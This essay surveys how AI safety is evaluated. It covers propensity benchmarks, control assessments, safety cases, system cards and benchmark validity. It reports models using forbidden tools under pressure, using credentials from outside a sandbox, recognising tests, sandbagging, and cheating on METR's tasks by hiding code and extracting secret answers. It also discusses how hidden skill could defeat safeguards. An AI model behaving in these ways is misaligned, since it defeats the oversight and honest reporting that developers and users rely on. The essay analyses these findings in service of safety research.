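- **Scarce resources:** the agent has less computing power and fewer tool calls left.
- **Self-preservation:** the agent may lose functions or face replacement.
- **Power:** success would bring the agent more authority and influence.
- **Weak oversight:** fewer people review the agent's actions, and it is less likely to be caught.

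The pressure came in twelve messages of rising intensity, at first from automated systems and later from senior executives. The agent had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 after each one. A scenario counted against the model if it used the forbidden tool at any point. The researchers also repeated the tests with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool. For example, they changed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" but kept the warnings about it. These are the percentages of scenarios in which each model used the forbidden tool:

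| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
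| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looks about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4. Under pressure, it uses the forbidden tool more than six times as often. Developers who tested only without pressure would have missed this difference. The rates also varied by subject, from an average of 34% in biological security to 56% in cybersecurity.

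Pressure may not explain the whole rise. A run under pressure could last 156 turns, compared with 12 without it, so the agent had more opportunities to give in and met more errors. If Claude Sonnet 4 had an independent 3.6% chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages, it would do so in 38% of scenarios even if pressure had no effect. It actually did so in 12.2%. The chances are surely not independent, since a model that resists once will probably resist again, but extra opportunities could account for a rise of this size. They explain the rise for Gemini 2.0 Flash less convincingly, because the same calculation gives 39% and the model reached 77.8%.

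The timing of the violations suggests that the messages mattered. Violations came early, on average after two or three of the twelve messages. With the original tool names, more than 90% of the violations by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B immediately followed a pressure message. Runs of the same length with neutral messages would show how much of the effect is due to pressure.

The effect of the tool's name is easier to interpret, since the name was the main thing that changed. Without an alarming name, the rate for o4-mini almost quadrupled. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the models react more to alarming words than to consequences. Some models may have failed to connect the harmless-sounding tool with the warning about it, in which case their behavior would reflect inattention as much as willingness to use a harmful tool. Either way, a developer who tested only tools with alarming names would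 get a falsely reassuring result.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the rates under pressure with the models' ratings on LMArena, a common measure of general ability. They found a correlation of only about 0.10 and concluded that capability and safe propensity are largely decoupled. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, had the highest rate, while Claude Sonnet 4, also rated highly on LMArena, had one of the lowest. These two cases show that capability doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The correlation is weak evidence for the broader conclusion, because with twelve models a result of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.6.

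Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, however, reports that more capable models scheme more often, meaning that they covertly pursue goals that conflict with what developers or users want. The rates varied greatly between tasks. Scheming takes planning, whereas misconduct in PropensityBench took only a single tool call, so capability may matter more for some kinds of misconduct than for others.

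### Answers about hypothetical cases

Asking a model what it would do is much easier than observing what it does, and many safety tests do this by describing a situation in a few sentences and offering a choice of answers. In one test, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent would do.

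Anyone who draws conclusions about agents from a questionnaire has to assume that the answers carry over to the same model when a scaffold gives it tools and memory, and that behaviour in the situations described carries over to the many situations of real use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption and point to four differences between answering and acting.

A model answering a questionnaire is given the important facts, but an agent has to find them. One example questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent at that company would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions an upgrade, and would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement. An agent can also combine many small, innocent-looking actions instead of choosing from a list. It responds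 to what happened at earlier steps, and its scaffold may prompt it to plan and reason in ways that a single question does not.

These differences make it risky to assume that the answers carry over, but they don't prove that the answers are wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their empirical evidence preliminary, and some of it concerns capability rather than propensity. For example, they cite a scaffold that raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds affect what models can do, not whether a model that says it would refuse a bribe would take one. They also note that small changes in wording can change a model's answers. This is a problem for questionnaires, but also for agent tests, as the renamed tools in PropensityBench showed.

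In several studies, models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when acting as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it could take actions. Good behavior in conversation is therefore a poor reason to trust a model as an agent. These studies don't test whether a model can predict its own behavior, because refusing a request is different from answering a question about what it would do.

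PropensityBench came closer to such a test. When the researchers asked the models whether the rules allowed them to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in more than 99% of scenarios, and many then used it under pressure. But the researchers asked only about permission, and a person who knows that speeding is illegal may still admit to doing it. To test the argument directly, researchers could ask each model how it would act in every scenario, run the scenarios, and compare. If models understated their misconduct but those that admitted to more of it also committed more, questionnaires would be useful for ranking models, though not for estimating how often they misbehave.

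Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat. For anything broader, they want evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. One way to get this evidence is to train models to have a known bad tendency, then check whether the test identifies those models across various scaffolds and situations. The multiple-choice questions that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used need the same evidence. Their method detected tendencies they had induced with instructions, but its estimates of risk aversion may not predict how an agent would handle real money.

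### Anecdotes, controls and contrived scenarios

Researchers who watch agents act still have to interpret what they see. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. They write that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes. If a chimpanzee makes the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan, the anecdote alone can't show whether it invented a name for the swan or made one sign for the water and another for the bird.

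Suppose a coding assistant deletes a log file that recorded its own mistake. From the transcript alone, evaluators would have to guess whether it was hiding the evidence or tidying up. They could instead run the same task many times, half with a log that records the mistake and half with a log that records no mistakes. If the assistant deletes both kinds equally often, they have no evidence of concealment.

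One good reply to this criticism is that a single clear counterexample can refute a developer's claim that a model never deceives its users, and a researcher looking for one needs neither a control group nor a representative sample. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, reports that some readers thought the paper summed up problems researchers had complained about for years, while others said in private that it missed the point. Mayne finds its main recommendations, including suitable controls and careful definitions, hard to dispute, and suspects that people disagree mainly about how far its criticisms apply.

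How far these objections apply depends on what the researchers claim. An anecdote can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is, and without a control it is weak evidence of a motive. PropensityBench has thousands of tests and a condition without pressure, but its scenarios can be criticised as contrived, since few workplaces have a safe tool that always fails next to a dangerous one that always works. Sehwag and colleagues defend this as a stress test, because people also tend to behave worse under pressure and real agents will sometimes face deadlines and shortages. That is a fair reason to run the test, but the 46.9% figure is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave at work, because nobody knows how often they will face such a choice.

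Giving a model a role can also change what a result means. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told eight models that they were in a simulation, assigned them crimes such as theft and kidnapping, and measured how often they used more violence or destruction than the crime required. They state that the experiment does not test whether a model would form criminal intentions on its own. It may show how a model would behave if a criminal recruited it, but a model that has been told it is in a simulation may treat the violence as part of a story.

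### What a propensity test should report

A developer should first describe the situations in the test and how it chose them. For the coding assistant, these could be a random sample of the company's past tasks, plus a separate set of impossible tasks where cheating is more likely. The developer should report the cheating rate for each set separately. Readers can then work out the overall rate for their own mix of tasks, and logs of real use can later show whether the assumed mix was right.

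Each set needs a control that changes only the feature under study. To find out whether impossible tasks cause cheating, the evaluators could pair each one with an almost identical version that can be solved. They should also publish their rule for what counts as cheating and check how reliably it works. Tang and colleagues, for example, inspected all 390 actions that their software had flagged as excessively harmful and found that 94% of the flags were correct.

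The rate should come with a margin of error, which evaluators can easily underestimate. Suppose they run 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the assistant cheats every time in two of them and never in the other 18. The rate is 10%. If they treat the 1,000 runs as independent, they get a 95% interval of about 8 to 12%. But they have tested only 20 scenarios, and in another 20 the assistant might have cheated in none or in five. If they calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios at random from the 20, it runs from 0 to 25%. Tang and colleagues resampled whole tasks in this way. Sehwag and colleagues report margins of mostly about one percentage point or less, but these reflect only the variation between three runs of the same scenarios, not the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. Even a wide interval may not account for behaviour too rare to appear in the sample.

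Some developers now publish such intervals. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model that writes computer code, includes a preliminary propensity evaluation with 95% intervals. It concludes that the model shows undesirable tendencies about as often as most of the open models in the comparison, though gpt-oss-120b did substantially better. A potential user can learn from this how the model compares with others, but not whether any of them is safe enough for a particular job.

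Finally, when evaluators reword the instructions or rename the tools without changing their meaning, the developer should report the rate for each version. If the coding assistant cheats in 30% of impossible tasks with one wording and 60% with another, reporting only the 45% average hides the most useful finding, because the company can choose which instructions to give. The developer should test the assistant again with the final instructions before it starts work. It should also say whether the assistant showed signs of recognising the test, since that might have changed how the assistant behaved.

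## Control: whether safeguards would hold, and how the three answers combine

Suppose the company's tests show that the coding assistant tries something harmful in one task out of 10,000. If it handles thousands of tasks a day, it will try something harmful every few days. The company can try to train the rate down further, or it can rely on the scanner and the human reviewer to catch the remaining attempts. A control assessment measures how far the company can rely on them.

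### Why the assessment assumes a hostile model

Evaluators test the safeguards as if the model were using all its skill to defeat them. Propensity tests cannot rule out that the model is hostile, so evaluators can justify this assumption without believing that it is. Safeguards that hold against a model that is always trying to defeat them should also hold against one that tries occasionally.

Ordinary safety engineering rarely makes this assumption. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system they want to show is safe, then state the conditions in which people will use it. They usually consider harm from the system's intended use, not from an adversary. In a control assessment, the adversary is part of the system. The boundary must include the scanner and the reviewer as well as the coding assistant, because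 the safety claim is about all three together. If the company doubles the reviewer's workload, the old result may no longer apply, even though the model hasn't changed.

The assumption can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. If 20% of staged attempts get past the safeguards, the evaluators have learned what would happen if the assistant turned against the company, not how likely it is to do so. An assistant that never makes such an attempt could be safe even with weak safeguards, but the company would need good evidence about the assistant's propensity to make one.

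### Stopped, or simply unable

Suppose evaluators stage 100 attempts at harm and five succeed. The safeguards may have stopped 95 attempts that would otherwise have worked. Or the model may have bungled 90 attempts by itself, and the safeguards stopped only five of the other ten. The difference matters if a new model never bungles an attempt but is no better at evading the safeguards. Five of its 100 attempts would succeed in the first case, and 50 in the second. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by recording which attempts would have failed even without safeguards.

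The distinction matters because a developer can inspect and repair a safeguard, but is usually trying to make the model more skilled. Companies' rules reflect this. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in a field such as biology or hacking must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. Below "High", the company can rely largely on the model's limited abilities.

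The same model can also come with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Fable's general release therefore cannot depend on the model being unable to do dangerous work in those fields. These safeguards are meant to stop people who misuse the model, not a model acting on its own, but the question of whether they would hold is the same.

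Safeguards have drawbacks, such as false alarms, and developers keep adjusting them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more dangerous requests getting through, so Anthropic needs a new test to show that the safeguards are as robust as before.

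### Three arguments in one safety case

Developers can set out the three answers in one structured argument, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this format to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the systems don't pose an unacceptable risk, so developers don't have to prove that harm is impossible.

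A developer can argue that the system cannot cause the harm, that it would not, or that safeguards would stop it. Any one of these arguments would be enough if the evidence for it were conclusive, but it rarely is, so developers combine them.

The argument that a system cannot do something assumes that evaluators got close to its best performance, that it was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and that nobody will later give it much better tools. This is usually the first safety argument to fail as models improve, because general progress in coding or science also tends to improve the skills evaluators worry about. It can fail without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

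The argument that a system would not do something assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. This argument could in principle hold however capable models become, because a more capable model need not have worse tendencies, but the evidence for it may become harder to interpret. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model. Most of the tasks could not be solved without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement, but Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder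 to predict.

The argument that safeguards would stop a model assumes that the evaluators' staged attempts were at least as skilful as the model's own would be, that the same safeguards are running in use, and that someone can intervene before the damage is done. This argument can still hold after the model becomes too capable for the argument from inability, if the developer strengthens the safeguards as the model improves. But the evidence no longer supports it once the model could make more skilful attempts than the evaluators did, so they have to repeat the assessment for each substantially stronger model.

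Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real case of this kind, made up of eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do harm unnoticed. The next three, about propensity, are that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe hidden misalignment that affects the model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, and that expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. The fifth and sixth claims concern safeguards. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

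Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if the misalignment is known or limited to some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is both hidden and general. In that worst case, the argument depends heavily on the claims that the models lack covert skill and that such misalignment is very unlikely. Three of the four limitations Anthropic lists could weaken one or both of those claims: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, capabilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

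Safety cases are beginning to cover training as well as release. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks before, proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

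The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alignment training, containment and monitoring as the three pillars of OpenAI's proposal. Alignment training supports the argument that the model would not do harm, and the other two support the argument that safeguards would stop it. None of the pillars depends on the model being too weak to do harm, which makes sense because in July OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside OpenAI.

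OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the later stages. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the whole system become more important. This division is reasonable, because a model that does useful work for customers cannot stay sealed off, but it also means that the company depends more on the model's good behaviour once mistakes can affect outsiders. OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage and uses several layers of protection so that no single failure is decisive. It says the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxes alone are not enough.

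In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to accept arguments that rest on unprincipled judgments, so that companies carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval. He also points out that blocking dangerous deployments doesn't address other risks, such as the theft of a company's research.

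Westover's main objection applies most strongly once a developer can no longer claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Of the other two arguments, one depends on how the model behaves in tests and the other on how well evaluators can imitate a hostile model. The objection is less persuasive for a narrow use, because the software company can list what its assistant has access to and have people check every important change, which it could not do for a general chatbot with millions of users. Without a written case, the company would still be relying on judgment, but outsiders would find it harder to see where.

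### Why multiplying the answers can mislead

It is tempting to combine the three answers by turning each into a number. Suppose the coding assistant attempts serious harm in one task out of 10,000, has the ability to succeed in 50% of those attempts, and gets past the safeguards in 5% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. These figures are invented for illustration. Over 10 million tasks, the expected number of harms is

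$$10{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 0.5\times 0.05=25.$$

The assistant makes 1,000 attempts, of which 500 are competent and 25 cause harm. If the propensity test understated the attempt rate tenfold, the expected number of harmful attempts is 250. The attempt rate could also be wrong by the largest factor. The ability figure can at most double, to 100%, and the safeguards' failure rate can rise at most twentyfold, but the attempt rate could be hundreds of times higher than the rate measured in a small test.

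The figure of 25 assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts. Only 2.5% of attempts succeed, so on average 39 fail for every one that causes harm. If the company noticed every failure and withdrew the assistant after the first, the chance of any harm would be about 2.5%. That risk might be acceptable if the harm were a faulty program that the company could restore from a backup, but not if it could kill thousands of people.

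Multiplication gives the right answer only if evaluators measure each factor in the cases that the earlier factors have left over:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{able}\mid\text{attempt})\times P(\text{safeguards fail}\mid\text{attempt, able}).$$

The vertical bar means "given". In practice, evaluators may take the three numbers from separate tests, in which case the safeguard figure may be an average over all attempts, including clumsy ones that could never have worked. Suppose half the attempts are clumsy and the safeguards catch all of those but miss 10% of the skilled ones. The average failure rate is 5%, but the relevant rate is the 10% for skilled attempts, which raises the expected number of harms from 25 to 50.

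Improvements in the model make the problem worse, because one improvement can change several factors. An assistant that becomes better at planning may succeed more often and also get past the safeguards more often. It may attempt harm more often too, if it notices opportunities that the old model missed. Here is how the expected harms might grow:

| Model | Attempts per 10,000 tasks | Able to succeed | Safeguards fail | Expected harms in 10 million tasks |
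|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1 | 50% | 5% | 25 |
| New model, more able | 1 | 90% | 5% | 45 |
| New model, also better at evading safeguards | 1 | 90% | 20% | 180 |
| New model, also attempts harm more often | 5 | 90% | 20% | 900 |

A developer who updated only the capability score would expect 45 harms and could get 900. Grey and Segerie make the related point that recognising a test and hiding a skill may each seem manageable, but together they could let a model pass its tests and behave differently in use. The measured attempt rate could then fall while the true rate stayed the same or rose.

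Dependence also matters when evaluators are unsure of their figures. Suppose they are 90% confident in the original numbers but see a 10% chance that the model is far more capable than it appeared and hid this during the tests. In that case, it attempts harm in one task out of 1,000, always has the ability to succeed, and gets past the safeguards half the time, which gives 5,000 harms. The overall expectation is

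$$0.9\times 25+0.1\times 5{,}000=522.5.$$

If the evaluators instead average each factor over the two possibilities and then multiply the averages, they get only about 99. This treats the bad values as if they occurred independently, when all three would occur together. Most of the expected harm comes from a possibility the evaluators consider unlikely, so refining their estimate of the 5% failure rate would help them much less than checking whether the model was hiding its skill.

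Anthropic's own case shows this dependence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic updated its August claims for Mythos 5.2 and found that the model's stronger covert capabilities weakened the first claim and parts of the third and fourth claims, about hidden misalignment. Anthropic concluded that its case still held because it had more evidence than it needed, and it treated the other claims, including those about safeguards, as unchanged. thezvi mostly accepts this but worries that a company that dismisses each small change could keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being credible. It is also unclear why stronger covert skills would leave the safeguard claims unchanged, since a model would use those skills to avoid notice.

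### Reading the system card for Claude Opus 5.5

In a system card, a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains evidence on capability, propensity and control, though not under those headings.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. It therefore has to rely on safeguards for known weapons, and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For novel weapons, it argues that the model is not capable enough. Its main evidence is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. This argument is sound if Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 correctly, but any mistake in that judgment would carry over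 to Opus 5.5.

The hacking claims are harder to assess. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every hacking evaluation in the card, yet Anthropic sees "no indication" that it can develop novel offensive capabilities. These findings are compatible, because a model can get better at known techniques without inventing new ones. But how strong this evidence is depends on how thorough the elicitation was and whether Anthropic said in advance which results would have changed its mind.

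The propensity results are mixed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it had been given. In the card's tests of the model as an agent, however, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. Those tests left out the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. A model can respect limits on its own actions and still be too willing to help a criminal, so the audit score does not establish that the model would resist misuse.

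The card's summary of control deals mainly with people who try to misuse the model. Anthropic reports that the cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a way for users to get the model to ignore its restrictions. It also set a wider safety margin than usual, which causes more false alarms. These findings don't show whether safeguards would stop the model if it acted against Anthropic itself. For that risk, the card refers to the August Risk Report and keeps its overall judgment that the danger of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Anthropic wrote that report before it released Opus 5.5, so the reader has to check whether the report's assumptions still hold given the new model's capabilities.

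Two outside organisations, Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release. The card's summary cites external testing to support one judgment, that the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. Anthropic describes the outside findings as "consistent with" this judgment. That is useful support, but findings can be consistent with a claim without ruling out its opposite. To judge how much the findings add, a reader would need to know which model version the testers had, how long they had it, and whether they could publish without Anthropic's approval.

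The doubling claim did not last long. thezvi reports that METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, though this was for a newer internal model, not Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2. thezvi argued that with a threshold of 2, Anthropic could not confidently say that Mythos 5.2 fell short. Seven weeks after the Opus 5.5 card, and a day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

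## Tests that measure something other than the danger

Suppose the coding assistant solves 80% of a set of hacking exercises. Its evaluators might infer that it is good at breaking into computers, and therefore that it could help a criminal attack a hospital. The first inference fails if the assistant saw the exercises during training and remembered the answers. The second fails if the hospital's network is nothing like the exercise machines, or if the criminal can't follow the assistant's instructions. Every safety conclusion drawn from a capability test depends on two inferences like these, one from a score to a capability and one from the capability to a harm.

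A test's construct validity is the strength of the inference from its scores to the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They check whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the trait, and whether scores predict what people later do outside the test. A model can also score poorly because of weak prompting or tools, but even an evaluator who gets the model's best performance may be measuring the wrong thing.

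### From a score to a capability

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024, with 29 experts reading the papers. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers found contested definitions especially among alignment benchmarks, where a term such as "harmlessness" can mean many things. Two models could swap places in a ranking depending on which meaning the designers chose.

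About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only about a third compared the models with people. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

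The review is good evidence that researchers often don't justify their tests, but weaker evidence about how many tests mislead, because a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review, which include many of the tests for dangerous capabilities. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

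SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 bugs from real software projects, using automatic checks to judge each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these bugs that models often failed to fix. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed checks that rejected correct fixes, which made models look less able than they were. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's bugs, which would make them look more able. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

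The two faults don't simply cancel out. On the flawed problems, which make up at least 16% of the benchmark, a model that fixes the bug correctly may fail while a model that has memorized the official fix passes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because the auditors chose to examine problems where they expected trouble.

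### Safety scores that follow general ability

Psychologists also check whether a test agrees with other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and differs from tests of other traits (discriminant validity). In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues applied discriminant validity to AI safety. They worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

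They first gave each model a single score for general ability. To do this they took its results on many capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of results that best captures how the models differ. They then ranked the models by general ability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. With $n$ models and no ties, the rank correlation is

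$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Such a safety benchmark would tell a developer almost nothing about the order of the models that the capability tests hadn't already shown. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training.

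A benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with capability may still measure something about safety. More capable models might be safer in some respects, for example because they understand instructions better, or because the companies that build the best models also spend the most on safety training. But a rising score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a developer's safety work succeeded, since the score would probably have risen anyway. A low correlation does not guarantee that a benchmark is valid, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

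The check therefore also needs its convergent half, which means finding out whether safety tests meant to measure the same thing agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both halves to 56 AI benchmarks. A developer could go further by comparing the safety scores of models with similar general ability.

### Three scores for one model

Even a well-chosen set of tasks can give very different results depending on how evaluators score them. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in the newsletter Transformer, describes over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR fits a curve of roughly this form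 to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used earlier for test questions. When $t$ equals $h$, the model has a 50% chance of success.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

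| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates vary so widely because the long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes pushed the crossing point to 270 hours, far longer than any task METR gave the model.

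Each way of scoring cheating measures something different. Counting a stolen answer as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to work the answer out. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem when it may only have looked up the answer, which it couldn't do with a real research problem. An evaluator worried about automated research should therefore distrust the highest figure. For an evaluator worried about models getting around restrictions, the cheating is itself a useful result, but a time horizon is the wrong way to report it.

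METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own results. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

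### From a capability to a harm

A valid score can still be a poor guide to danger, because people have to turn a model's answers into actions. This matters most in biology, where models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. Experts wrote the questions for one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, in technical language, and answering them takes no skill in handling cells or equipment. Yet high scores on it are often taken as a sign that a model could help a beginner make a virus.

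Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this link with people in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 volunteers with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Both groups first had four hours of training in using such models.

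Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked alone on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in the cells. The researchers gave the volunteers goals but no instructions, and the volunteers had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

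Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without a model is 6.6%, this interval is compatible with models lowering the rate to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%, so the result rules out a very large effect but not a doubling.

The researchers had expected far more people to finish, with success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and calculated that 75 people in each group would be enough. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a twofold increase in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models gave no help.

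The other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

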